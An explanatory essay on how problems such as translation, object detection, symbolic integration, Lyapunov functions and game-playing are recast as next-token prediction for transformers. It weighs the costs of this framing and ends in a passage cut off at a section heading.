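# What transformers can solve by sequence prediction, and whether models that are not agents are limited

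## How does a problem become a sequence to predict?

A transformer is a type of neural network, which is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that engineers set by training the program on examples. Most of the well-known AI systems of the 2020s, including chatbots, are built on transformers that first learned a single task, estimating what comes next in a sequence. Researchers have used this method to translate languages, write computer code, play chess, model proteins and steer robots. It applies to all of these problems because people can restate each one as a sequence with its ending missing.

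This success raises the questions of how much sequence prediction can solve and whether a system that only predicts must be weaker than an agent. An agent is a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on a goal. To answer these questions, we first need to explain what prediction is and how to turn a problem into a sequence to predict.

### Tokens, probabilities and a penalty

A token is one item of the discrete sequence that a model reads and predicts. In text it is usually a word or a piece of a word. Williamson's lecture notes for mathematicians, *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), split the sentence "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, including "tick", "led", "ech", "id" and "na". The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and represents each one as a whole number. Tokens can also come from data other than language. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (Boué,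 2025) lists pixels, amino acids and the time stamps of a forecast as equally good tokens.

The oldest way to predict the next token is to count which tokens followed the same context before. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, produced imitation English by opening a book at random, reading until he met the word he had just written, and copying the word that followed it. The method fails with more than a word or two of context, because most sensible phrases have never occurred before. When Williamson wrote his notes, Google found no page containing the words "tickled an echidna". A useful predictor must therefore assign reasonable probabilities to continuations that nobody has written.

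The chain rule of probability explains why next-token predictions are enough to describe whole sequences. The probability of a sequence equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on:

p(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The equation is exact, whatever the tokens stand for. So a program that can assign a probability to each possible next token also assigns one to every possible whole sequence. It can also produce sequences by repeatedly sampling a token, adding it to the input, and predicting the next one. This is called autoregressive generation.

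Suppose a model reads a three-token text, predicting each token before seeing it, and gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The model's probability for the whole text is their product, 0.1. Products of thousands of such fractions become unmanageably small, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and flip the sign so that lower is better. The log loss for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. The losses for the three tokens are 1, 2 and about 0.32 bits, which add up to about 3.32 bits, or −log₂ 0.1.

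The log loss is zero for a token that the model predicted with certainty and infinite for one that it had ruled out, so a model with a good log loss gives some probability to every plausible token. The lowest achievable average loss is usually above zero because real sequences are not fully predictable. For example, many words can follow "My favourite colour is". Williamson shows that a model that matched the source of its data perfectly would have an expected loss equal to the entropy of that source, which is Shannon's measure of how unpredictable it is.

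### What the network does and what training changes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and tested it first on translation. The network converts each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes all the vectors through a stack of similar blocks. In each block, an operation called attention adds a weighted average of information from the other positions to each vector, with weights that depend on what those positions contain. A small ordinary network then processes each vector separately. For next-token prediction, a mask prevents each position from using information from later ones. After the last block, the network converts each vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

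The network makes a prediction at every position at once. Boué describes the targets as the input shifted by one, so a text of n tokens supplies n − 1 scored predictions without human labelling. Training starts from random parameters. Gradient descent then computes, for each parameter, which small change would lower the loss on a batch of text, adjusts all the parameters accordingly, and repeats. Williamson reproduces samples from a small transformer at several points during its training on Shakespeare, each prompted with "to be or not". After 200 steps the continuation is a jumble of letters. After 1,000 it contains words and a speaker's name in capitals. By step 2,400 the line reads "To be or not to be some of you shall know", a poor but recognisable imitation of Shakespeare.

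During training the model always predicts from the true earlier tokens, never from its own output. This is teacher forcing, and it is what allows all the positions of a text to train in parallel. At use there is no true text to condition on: the model has to continue from what it has already produced, with one pass through the network for every new token. (Williamson points out that this is why input tokens are typically much cheaper to buy than output tokens.)

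A base model has had only this kind of training, on a fixed dataset. The loss of such models falls very regularly as they grow. The usual formula is L = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β), where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, L∞ is the entropy of the source, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. Williamson credits these scaling laws with much of the enormous investment of recent years. However, they describe the average loss over all tokens, which can keep improving while a model still lacks a particular skill.

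Williamson pictures a base language model as a slightly lossy compression of the internet, about as likely as the internet to insult, lie or lapse into gibberish. Developers turn a base model into a product by training it further. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In reinforcement learning, they train the model on its own outputs, with rewards for the results. Many current models also write a chain of thought before answering, a run of intermediate tokens that they can then read as part of their input.

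### Writing a task as a sequence

To turn a problem into a sequence, researchers write the input as tokens and append the answer as tokens, often with a marker in between. They train the model on many such pairs. Once it is trained, they give it only the input and let it continue the sequence. A few lines of ordinary code then convert the continuation into the form the answer should have.

Translation is easy to frame as sequence prediction because the input and output are already text. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced T5, a model that treats every language task as turning input text into output text. For translation, it receives the string "translate English to German: That is good." and the training target is "Das ist gut." If each German word is one token and we ignore the full stop, the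 model assigns a probability to "Das" given the English, then to "ist" given the English and "Das", then to "gut" given everything before it. If those probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss for the pair is 3.32 bits, and gradient descent adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The procedure contains nothing about German grammar. The opening phrase specifies the task, and Raffel and colleagues found that its exact wording made little difference.

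Finding the objects in a photograph looks much less like a text to continue. The usual output is a set of rectangles, each with a label such as "dog", and specialists had designed elaborate networks and loss functions around those rectangles. Chen, Saxena and colleagues (2021), in *Pix2seq*, wrote each object as five tokens: the top, left, bottom and right edges of its box, then its class. Edges are continuous quantities, so they divided the image into a grid of, say, 1,000 steps and rounded. Codes above 1,000 stand for classes. One of their sample sequences, for an image with three objects, begins

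327 370 653 444 1001 544 135 987 338 1004

The first five numbers describe an object of class 1001 with its upper edge at step 327. The next two groups of five each describe an object of class 1004, and a 0 marks the end of the sequence. Rounding loses very little precision, and with 600 steps it loses none for an image 600 pixels on a side. A separate part of the network, the encoder, turns the photograph's pixels into vectors rather than tokens, and the part that generates the sequence attends to those vectors while it produces the numbers one at a time.

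On COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, this generic recipe scored 43.0 in average precision (a combined measure of finding the objects and placing the boxes well). Two established purpose-built detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN (the latter with an improved training schedule), both scored 42.0 with a comparable image-processing network. The one-point difference means little, but the generic recipe matched these detectors without their specialised machinery.

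A question with a numerical answer needs one more step, which is to turn the number into text. One of the T5 tasks asks how similar two sentences are on a scale from 1 to 5. The human ratings came mostly in steps of 0.2, so Raffel and colleagues rounded every score to the nearest step and wrote it as a string, such as "2.6" for 2.57. This turns predicting a score into choosing among 21 strings. At test time a program converts the model's output back into a number, and any output that is not a number between 1 and 5 counts as wrong.

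When numbers become tokens, the training loss no longer accounts for the distance between them. Log loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so at any given position a model gets the same loss whether it puts the remaining probability on near misses or on large errors. If the network represents 2.4 as closer to 2.6 than 5.0 is, it has to learn that from the examples.

### One format for many tasks

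In T5, people prepared the question-and-answer pairs. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had tried leaving out that step with GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained only to predict what came next in about 8 million web pages (40 GB of text). In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) reasoned that the web is already full of tasks with the answers attached. For example, one page in the training data quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and finds it somewhat better in French, "parfum". To predict that last word well, a model has to do a bit of translation.

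They also made a more formal argument. A translation example can be written as one sequence containing the instruction, the English text and the French text. Ordinary supervised training scores only the French part, while language modelling scores the entire sequence. A model with the lowest possible loss on the whole sequence would therefore also have the lowest possible loss on the French part. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced the model, concluded that such tasks are a subset of general language modelling, so more data and computing power should improve performance on them.

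Radford and colleagues got GPT-2 to summarise an article by adding "TL;DR:" (short for "too long, didn't read") after it and letting the model continue. The summaries were barely better than three random sentences from the article. But their score fell by 6.4 points when the team removed the "TL;DR:", so the prompt was triggering a behaviour the model had learned in training. GPT-2 is now obsolete, and in 2026 Williamson took it for granted that most mathematicians had asked a language model a question and received a useful answer.

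*A Unified Sequence Interface for Vision Tasks* (Chen, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) extended this unification beyond text by training one network on four tasks: drawing boxes around objects, tracing their outlines, locating body joints and writing captions. It represented outlines as lists of corner coordinates. All four tasks shared a vocabulary of about 35,000 tokens, most of them pieces of words and 1,000 of them grid positions. Each sequence began with a short prompt naming the task, followed by the answer. The prompt tokens had zero weight in the loss, so the network trained only on producing answers. It scored slightly higher than the specialised baselines on boxes and captions, and about two points below the strongest baseline on outlines and joints.

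Two papers from 2024 took the idea of a common format to extremes. *Everything is a Video* (Hudson, Slack and colleagues, 2024) uses small images. A sentence becomes a video in which each word fills one frame of 64 by 64 pixels, and a sound becomes an image of its frequencies. After a separator frame, the network draws the answer, which text-recognition software then reads. Each predicted frame is scored by its visual similarity to the true one rather than by log loss. *Beyond Language Models* (2024) uses bytes, the units in which computers store every file. Its model, bGPT, predicts the next byte, whether the file holds text, audio, an image or a record of a processor's internal states, and it needs only 256 symbols plus one for padding.

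### What the format costs

Representing data as bytes produces long sequences, which take a lot of computation. Attention compares every position with every other, so doubling the length of a sequence quadruples the number of comparisons. Even a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, at one byte per colour value, is 12,288 bytes long, which makes about 150 million pairs of positions. *Beyond Language Models* reduces the number of comparisons by cutting the file into patches, with one transformer working across patches and a second predicting the bytes inside each. Other teams shortened the task instead. Hudson and colleagues left the counterfactual and multiple-choice questions out of a video-reasoning dataset because the sequences would have been too long, so their results on that dataset cover only its descriptive questions.

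Long outputs are also slow to generate, because each token needs its own pass through the model. An average COCO photograph contains seven objects, which take a manageable 35 or so tokens. Even so, Chen and colleagues named slow generation as a major limitation of Pix2seq and said the model would need further work before it suited real-time detection.

A second drawback is that a sequence has an order even when the problem has none. The objects in a photograph form an unordered set, and the chain rule works for any ordering of them, but someone has to choose one. Chen and colleagues compared sorting the objects by size (largest first), by distance from the corner (nearest first), by class, and at random, with a new shuffle each time the image came up. Random shuffling gave the best precision and recall (the share of the true objects that the model finds). They guess that this is because a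 model that skips an object under a fixed order has no later chance to mention it.

Shuffling the objects adds loss that training cannot remove. Seven distinct objects can be arranged in 5,040 orders, so about 12.3 bits of the loss for such an image reflect only which order was drawn. The effect is visible in the network's attention, which spreads over the whole image when the network predicts the first coordinate of a new object, then settles on one object once that coordinate is fixed.

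The order in which text is usually written may not suit the computation. For example, the leading digit of a sum comes first, but it can depend on carries from all the digits to its right. A chain of thought eases this difficulty by letting the model work out the sum in a convenient order before it writes the answer, though this makes the sequence longer.

The last cost is examples. A purpose-built detector contains a good deal of human knowledge about boxes before it sees its first photograph. Pix2seq contains almost none and has to get it from data. Faster R-CNN usually needs fewer passes through the training set, and Chen and colleagues think this built-in knowledge is the likely reason. Their own best result, 50.0, came from a larger network that had first trained on a second collection of 1.7 million labelled images; without that collection their best was 45.0. Raffel and colleagues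 measured the same dependence in text. On a reading-comprehension test their baseline got 80.9% of answers exactly right after pre-training on web text, and 50.3% when it trained on the test's own examples alone. (The pre-training was itself a prediction task, slightly different from GPT-2's: delete 15% of the tokens from a passage and have the model generate the missing stretches.)

A model can also learn the defects in its training examples. Pix2seq often ended its list before it had named every object, and Chen and colleagues suspected that this was partly because human annotators had missed objects themselves. If so, stopping early was the correct prediction by the standard of log loss. They added fake boxes to the training sequences, with "noise" as the correct label, so that the model could safely continue listing and a program could sort the results afterwards. Doing this during fine-tuning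 raised recall from 55.4 to 61.6 in the version of the model with extra training data. However, the fix relies on hand-made knowledge about object detection, which Pix2seq was promoted as not needing.

### Why "it can be written as prediction" is nearly empty

Prediction is a universal method only in a sense too weak to be of much use, even though it has been applied to boxes, bytes and films turned into words.

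Any function can be turned into a sequence to predict if each input and each output has a finite description. The sequence consists of the input's description as a string of symbols, a separator, and the output's description. A perfect next-token predictor for the output then exists, since a rule can give probability 1 to each correct symbol. Real-valued answers fit after rounding, as with the similarity scores. Problems with several acceptable answers also fit, because the predictor can divide its probability among them. Behaviour fits too, with everything observed so far as the input and the next action as the output.

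Writing a problem as a sequence of inputs and outputs doesn't show that a transformer can solve it, because even problems that no computer can solve fit this format. A telephone directory fits, with names as inputs and numbers as outputs, but even a very capable model can't predict the number of a subscriber who is missing from the data. The best move in any chess position fits too. So does the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Each program has a correct answer, so the sequences are well defined, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer the question correctly for every program.

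Williamson makes a related point with two fill-in-the-gap puzzles, both of which are next-token prediction. The first is from the opening of a 1909 algebra book and concerns a monkey called Genius; the reader can make only a few sensible guesses. The second is a missing symbol in a proof from Robin Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry*. Somebody who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can fill it in with near certainty, but everybody else is stuck. Williamson uses the puzzles to argue against the view that next-token prediction is a shallow statistical game, and the proof does show that predicting a single token can be very demanding. It also shows that we can't tell how hard a task is from the label "next-token prediction".

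The reason for "nearly" is an engineering result. One architecture, one loss and one training procedure worked on translation, bounding boxes and captions with very little redesign. The chain rule of probability doesn't imply this, so it was a discovery about transformers and their training data. Finding out how far it extends requires asking three separate questions about any given problem.

Whether a transformer can learn the mapping from problems to answers depends on the network, the training and the data. A transformer of fixed size does a fixed amount of computation per token, so for some problems there may be no setting of the parameters that gives the right answers. Even if a good setting exists, gradient descent may never reach it. The examples must also determine the answer, or at least make it guessable.

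The formal argument for GPT-2 settles none of these, because it concerns a model that already has the lowest possible loss. Radford and colleagues acknowledged that the real problem is reaching that loss. In their preliminary experiments, with the tasks set up as neat sequences, sufficiently large models learned them from plain language modelling, but much more slowly than with direct supervision.

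French shows how to tell the three apart. Radford and colleagues had filtered non-English pages out of their data, and a language detector found only about 10 MB of French in the 40 GB that remained. On a standard test of translation from English into French, GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations, on a scale up to 100), slightly worse than replacing words one by one using an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 from French into English, helped by its strong model of English. The baseline T5 network had about 220 million parameters, a seventh as many as GPT-2, yet it reached 39.8 BLEU into French when trained from scratch on translation pairs alone. So a far smaller transformer can express a decent mapping from English to French, and ordinary training can find it. The comparison is rough, since T5 reads the source sentence with a separate encoder and the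 two teams may have scored their output differently. Still, the gap is so wide that the lack of French in the training data is by far the most likely explanation for GPT-2's low score.

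## Which kinds of problem have transformers solved by prediction?

The best-known successes of next-token prediction are language and computer code, which models learn from web pages, books and public code. Code is easier to check than prose because anyone can run a program and see whether it passes its tests. However, developers also train today's assistants with rewards, so it is hard to tell how much of their skill comes from prediction. The effect of prediction is easier to see in mathematics, because researchers have trained ordinary transformers from scratch on problems and answers, then compared them with software that specialists wrote for the same job.

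### Symbolic integration

Integrating a function means finding another function whose derivative is the original. Differentiation follows a short list of rules, but integration often needs a trick, and computer algebra systems such as Mathematica contain a lot of code for it. *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (Lample and Charton, 2019) treats integration as translation from a function into its integral. Each token is a number, a variable, an operator such as +, or a function such as cos. Each operator comes before what it applies to, so x + 5 becomes "+ x 5", which makes brackets unnecessary.

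The 80 million training pairs came from three methods. In the forward method, a program generated a random function and SymPy, a free computer algebra system, tried to integrate it. In the backward method, the program generated the answer and differentiated it to get the problem, because differentiation is far easier than integration. The remaining pairs came from integration by parts, a textbook rule that turns known integrals into new ones.

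The model could produce more than one answer to a problem, because beam search keeps several of the most probable partial sequences at each step instead of one. A program differentiated each answer, compared the result with the original function, and counted the problem as solved if any answer was right.

On 500 problems from the backward method, the model's single best answer was right 98.4% of the time. Mathematica, with a limit of 30 seconds per problem, solved 84.0%, Maple 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%. Second-order differential equations were harder. The model's single best answer was right only 40.8% of the time, compared with 61.6% for Mathematica. Generating 50 candidates and checking them raised the model's score to 81.0%, so it needed checking as well as prediction to beat Mathematica on these equations.

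The test problems also favoured the transformer, because they came from the same backward generator as half of its training pairs. Lample and Charton left forward problems out of the comparison because a computer algebra system had, by construction, already solved all of them. Backward problems tend to be long with short answers, while forward problems tend to be short with long answers. A model trained only on backward pairs solved 27.5% of forward problems, even with 50 candidate answers, and failed on functions as simple as x⁵ sin x. A model trained only on forward pairs solved 17.2% of backward problems. Training on all three kinds brought every score to at least 94%. The model therefore did well on the kinds of problem it was trained on, but little of that ability transferred to problems of a different shape.

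Later critics found a closer overlap between the training and test data. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) reports an analysis in which up to 74% of the test expressions differed from a training expression only by a constant or a sign. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) describes the check, which replaced every coefficient with the same symbol, and expresses doubt that splitting such a dataset can produce an independent test set.

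Welleck, West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, found that Lample and Charton's trained model could handle near-copies but often had not learned the rule behind them. The model integrated 30 cos(39x) correctly, but for 17 cos(83x) it answered (1/17) sin(83x) instead of (17/83) sin(83x). With coefficients between 1 and 100, its top-ranked answer for a cosine was wrong 28% of the time, and all 50 candidates were wrong 11% of the time. It could integrate x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ separately but not their sum. It even failed to integrate the constant −104. The correct answer is −104x, but the model proposed x² + 2x − (x + 25)², which has a derivative of −48.

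The lead over Mathematica was also much smaller in a later study. In *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses*, Kubota and colleagues (2021) combined eight learned models and accepted whichever answer passed the differentiation check. They reached 99.79% and Mathematica 98.30%, a gap of 1.5 points, compared with more than 14 in 2019. According to Shafiq and colleagues, Kubota's team also concluded that LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time, suited the task better than transformers.

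A generic sequence model learned a great deal of integration from examples alone, which was surprising in 2019. The claim that it outperformed Mathematica holds for one set of problems, which came from a generator also used to train the model. Shafiq and colleagues note that when a computer algebra system fails, it should do so by running out of time, whereas a transformer can return a wrong answer that someone then has to catch.

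### Lyapunov functions

With integration, good software already existed. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, chose a problem for which no general method is known. A dynamical system is a set of equations that give the rate of change of some quantities from their present values. It is stable around a resting point if it stays close whenever it starts close enough. In 1892 the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov proved that a system dx/dt = f(x) with its resting point at zero is stable if somebody can find a function V with these properties:

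V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, V(x) → ∞ as x moves away without limit, and ∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ 0

The last condition means that V never increases as the system moves. V behaves like the energy of a ball slowing down in a bowl. For the system dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −y, the function V = x² + y² works, because it changes at the rate −2x² − 2y². For most systems V is harder to find, and Lyapunov's theorem provides no method for finding it.

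The tokens were much like those for integration, but numbers were split into smaller pieces, so 2.1 became 21 followed by a power of ten. To get training data without being able to solve the problem, Alfarano and colleagues worked backward, choosing a random V and then building a system that it fits. Because setting f equal to −∇V would have reduced finding V to integration, they multiplied each component by a random non-negative function and added random motion at right angles to ∇V, which doesn't change the value of V. They did not scale the perpendicular vectors to length one, because the length of ∇V would then have appeared in the equations and revealed part of the answer to the model.

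A model trained on a million such polynomial systems solved 99% of new ones from the same generator. It also solved 73% of systems produced in the opposite order, by generating the equations first and keeping those that an existing solver could handle. It transferred much better than the integration model did. The researchers then added 300 solved examples of an easier problem, in which V may also be zero away from the resting point. These examples were 0.03% of the training set, but they raised the score on the solver-checked systems from 73% to 83% and the score on the easier problem from 35% to 89%.

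The main test used random polynomial systems of two to five equations, after removing those that were obviously unstable. The model found a Lyapunov function for 10.1% of them. A standard solver, which looks for functions that are sums of squared polynomials, found one for 0.7%. The best of three neural-network tools reached 2.1%, but it was built to find functions valid near the resting point, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it. Nobody knows how many of these random systems are stable, so the model didn't necessarily fail on the other 90%. The model took about 14 seconds per system, including verification, compared with 935 for the standard solver.

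The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-five first-year master's students each had half an hour for three problems and solved 9% of them, while the model scored 84% on the test set the problems came from. Professional mathematicians with more time would presumably have done better.

The transformer and its training were standard, but the model was allowed 50 guesses per system, and separate software checked them. For polynomial systems, this software tests the conditions algebraically. The model found functions for 12.7% of the other systems. For those systems, one checker works numerically and another guarantees the conditions only inside a ball around the resting point, so some of the functions would need further proof that they meet the conditions everywhere.

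### Algebra with a fast exact method

Transformers look much less impressive on problems that a short, reliable algorithm can solve. In *CALT*, a software library for this kind of experiment, Kera, Arakawa and Sato (2025) trained small models on 100,000 examples per task. One task was to factorise numbers built from two to five different primes below 100, such as 108,606,433 = 13 × 37 × 43 × 59 × 89. The model got every factor right for 74.5% of the numbers. A program that tries dividing by each of the 25 primes below 100 would factorise all of them correctly.

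Results were similar for multiplying polynomials. Kera and colleagues wrote each polynomial as a list of coefficients and exponents, so x₁ + x₂ became C1 E1 E0 + C1 E0 E1. The model expanded 81.2% of products correctly with ordinary whole numbers, and 31.7% in arithmetic modulo 7, where numbers wrap around after 6. When they trained it to write out each partial product before the final answer, the score modulo 7 rose to 74.2%. These experiments were meant to demonstrate a software library, not to reach the highest possible accuracy, but prediction would not be the sensible way to multiply small polynomials even with more tuning.

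Some calculations fall between these tasks and the Lyapunov problem, because exact methods exist for them but can take impossibly long. One is computing a Gröbner basis, which replaces a set of polynomial equations with an equivalent set in a more convenient form. The standard algorithms have a worst-case running time that grows doubly exponentially. Shafiq and colleagues describe transformers that write the basis directly, first for up to five variables and then, with a tree-shaped form of attention, for 13. Although it is easy to test whether the output is a Gröbner basis, it is hard to test whether it is the basis of the original equations.

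This helps to explain why most of the 76 studies in their survey used machine learning to guide an exact algorithm rather than replace it. Many exact algorithms involve choices that affect their speed but not the correctness of their result. In one study, a transformer made these choices for border bases, a relative of Gröbner bases, and sped up the computation by a factor of 3.5. *AlphaIntegrator* (2024) took a similar approach to integration, using a transformer to propose the next step and a tree search to explore the proposals. For each integral it solved, the search visited 12.9 positions on average, compared with 25.6 for SymPy's own search. A bad prediction in such a system mostly wastes time, and a correct answer depends on the search and the exact rules as much as on the predictor.

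### Images, video and sound

Pictures have no natural vocabulary of tokens, and in 2023 and 2024 researchers disagreed about whether models needed one to generate them. Many image and video generators use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise added to pictures. To make a new picture, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, working on the whole image at once instead of one token after another.

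*Emu* (2023) combined this method with prediction. Its transformer read text and images in one sequence and predicted what came next. Text entered as tokens and images as lists of continuous numbers, and the model trained by regression to approximate the next list. A separate diffusion model then turned the predicted numbers into a picture.

Its successor, *Emu3* (2024), removed the diffusion model. A separate component converts images and videos into discrete tokens and back, and one transformer, trained from scratch on text, images and video together, predicts the next token of any kind. It generates video in order and can also continue an existing video. On VBench, a set of tests for turning text into video, its developers found that it competes with video diffusion models, though it does not necessarily beat them. Their result suggests that good video does not require diffusion.

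*Emu3* has the subtitle "Next-Token Prediction is All You Need", which omits the tokenizer, the component that produces the tokens. The tokenizer determines which details of an image reach the transformer. People had been writing for thousands of years, so a code for text already existed, but researchers had to build one for video.

The frame-by-frame system of Hudson and colleagues, which turns every task into a short film, shows how well a common format works without much training data. They trained a separate network from scratch for each task. It classified 97.1% of spoken digits correctly, a little above the 95.8% of an older purpose-built network. On small photographs in ten categories it reached 89.1%, against 90.0% for a standard image network without extra data and 99.5% for a large vision transformer that had first trained on other images. On the sentiment of film reviews it scored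 75.5%, below the 81.2% of BERT-base, a common language model. Part of that gap came from cutting every review off after 20 words or punctuation marks. Hudson and colleagues also say that much of the training time went into learning to draw words instead of learning the task. A model already trained on ordinary text would not have needed to learn the alphabet from the task's examples.

### Masking compared with next-token prediction

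BERT and related transformers train by masking, which means they predict hidden tokens in a sequence from the tokens on both sides. This suits data that are all present from the start, such as a finished sentence or a protein. But in each pass the model learns from predicting only the hidden tokens, while a next-token model learns from predicting the token at every position. Masking also doesn't directly give a probability for the whole sequence or an order for generating its tokens. Next-token prediction gets both from the chain rule.

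In *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees*, Breccia, Gerace and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on the same data. They turned each whole number into a string of ones and zeros that records the shape of its prime factorisation but not the primes themselves. Every prime becomes 10 and every product of two different primes becomes 1010, so the numbers from 2 to 6 read 10, 10, 1100, 10, 1010. Encoding the first 100 billion numbers this way produced a long text that follows a completely known rule. They trained a GPT-2-type network from scratch on this text.

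With next-token training, the model got about 40% of the strings right when it continued the text, compared with just under 10% for the baseline, a hidden Markov model (a simpler statistical model of sequences). The model did equally well on numbers around 10¹⁵, ten thousand times larger than any it had trained on. It also gave low probabilities to runs of four or more consecutive numbers in which no number has a repeated prime factor. Such runs are impossible because one of any four consecutive numbers is divisible by 4. Predicting primes was harder. About 30% of the numbers it predicted to be prime were prime, and it identified about 30% of the actual primes.

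For masked training, the researchers hid 15% of the tokens, following the standard practice of replacing most of them with a blank, swapping some for random tokens and leaving a few unchanged. In the best settings, the model recovered a little over 40% of the hidden tokens. The experiment shows that either objective can extract structure from the sequence, but not which extracts more, because the two scores measure different things. The masked-training score counts single tokens with true text on both sides, while the other counts complete strings in a continuation that the model wrote itself.

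Breccia and colleagues list protein structure prediction among the achievements of transformers, and the usual example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. AlphaFold 2 relies on attention, but its designers built the network around comparisons between related proteins and the geometry of atoms, and they trained it on structures measured in laboratories. AlphaFold 3 produces the positions of atoms by diffusion. Neither version generates a protein's structure one token at a time, so their success is evidence for attention and expert design, but little evidence for next-token prediction.

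Two other biology models are only partial examples of transformers trained by next-token prediction. ESM3, which designs proteins, is a transformer, but it trained by filling in masked tokens for a protein's sequence, shape and function rather than predicting the next one. Evo 2 trained by predicting the next letter of DNA, but it uses attention in only some of its layers and a form of convolution in the rest.

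Some well-known models of medical, numerical and behavioural data work more like language models that predict the next token. Delphi-2M, a modified GPT-2, takes a person's past diagnoses as tokens and predicts the next diagnosis and when it will come. Chronos, a forecasting model from Amazon, rounds the values in a time series to a fixed set of levels and predicts them as if they were words. Centaur is a language model trained further on psychology experiments written out as text to predict which option a participant chose. TabPFN is less like a language model. It is trained on artificial tables and predicts missing values in a column from the other rows, whose order carries no meaning.

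### What the successful cases share

All the strong results used a great deal of data, which in mathematics the researchers generated themselves. For integrals and Lyapunov functions, it is easy to start with an answer and construct a problem that it solves, so they could produce millions of examples of a problem that they couldn't solve directly. The risk is that the model learns patterns that come from the way the examples were generated. Lample and Charton's backward pairs, for example, taught the model that integration shortens expressions, which was true of the generated examples but isn't true of integration in general. Shafiq and colleagues complain that computer algebra lacks shared collections of test problems, so most studies of Gröbner bases still train and test on random data from the same program. Integration does have independent test problems, including more than 72,000 written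 for a system called RUBI.

A stable code also makes prediction easier. The symbol for cosine means the same thing in every equation, and the same words recur across the millions of documents used to train a text model. Hudson and colleagues' networks had to learn their code from scratch for each task, and *Emu3* needed a good code before its transformer could begin predicting.

Checking is the least obvious advantage because it happens outside the model. A predictor that is right once in 50 tries can solve problems if a reliable checker identifies the right try, but it is nearly useless without one. Checking nearly doubled a model's score on second-order differential equations without changing its parameters. It cannot help when every candidate is wrong, as Welleck and colleagues showed with the simple cosines for which all 50 candidates failed.

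Meeting all of these conditions does not guarantee success. The sequence of prime factorisations has unlimited data, a fixed code and answers that a short program can verify, yet the model got most of it wrong. One likely reason is that its data contained only the shapes of the factorisations, not the numbers, so it had to infer its position in the sequence from recurring patterns. Polynomial multiplication also meets the conditions, but the exact method is so fast that nobody needs a prediction. The Lyapunov result is the most useful mathematical result because solvers were slow or did not exist, and a good guess was easy to test.

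## Can a model trained on recorded behaviour learn to act?

To act, a model has to keep making choices in situations that its own earlier choices helped to produce. If a robot knocks over a cup, for example, it has to carry on with the drink spilled. The Lyapunov model did not have to deal with this, because a wrong answer to one problem had no effect on the next.

Researchers turn acting into prediction by recording a person or program that can already do the task. The record of one attempt, called a trajectory, lists what the demonstrator observed (o), what it did (a) and sometimes what reward it got (r):

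o₁, a₁, r₁, o₂, a₂, r₂, …

The model learns to predict each action from what came before it. This is called imitation learning, and its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses only a fixed set of recordings. When the model runs, ordinary code adds the latest observation to the sequence, the model predicts an action, and the code sends that action to the motors or the game. The next observation then comes from the robot's surroundings or the game.

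### Asking for a high score

Cloning copies bad demonstrations as faithfully as good ones. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by telling the model how well each attempt turned out. It replaces each reward with the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. If an attempt earned rewards of 0, 1 and 2, its returns-to-go are 3, 3 and 2. The model predicts each action from the returns-to-go, observations and actions so far. When the model is used, a person enters the return they want, and the code subtracts each reward from that number as the model earns it.

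In a small demonstration, researchers trained a model only on random walks through a network of points. The task was to find the shortest path to a goal, with a reward of −1 for every step before reaching it. When the researchers asked for the highest possible return from each point, the model produced optimal paths, although it had not been shown how to search for them.

Decision Transformer was also tested on four Atari games, using 500,000 steps recorded during another program's training. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, it scored 267.5 on Breakout. The same network without the returns scored 138.9, and CQL, a leading reinforcement learning method for fixed datasets, scored 211.1. On Qbert, Decision Transformer scored 15.4 and CQL scored 104.2. Across nine datasets of simulated walking and running, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4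 for plain cloning.

Much of this gain may come from picking out the good attempts. When Chen, Lu and colleagues cloned only the best-scoring part of each dataset, the results were often about as good. On one set of mediocre walking data, cloning the best quarter scored 80.9 and Decision Transformer 74.0. (Choosing the right fraction takes trial runs, which Decision Transformer doesn't need.)

The method also has trouble combining the good parts of different attempts. Suppose one driver takes the fast road from A to B and then gets lost, while another takes the slow road to B and then drives straight to C. The best route takes the fast road to B and then goes straight to C. But the driver who took the fast road got lost later, so the data records a poor return for that trip, and asking the model for a high return at A doesn't lead it to take the fast road. A method that estimates how good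 it is to be at B can join the two halves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this problem trajectory stitching and lists it as the central limitation of the approach.

### One network for 604 tasks

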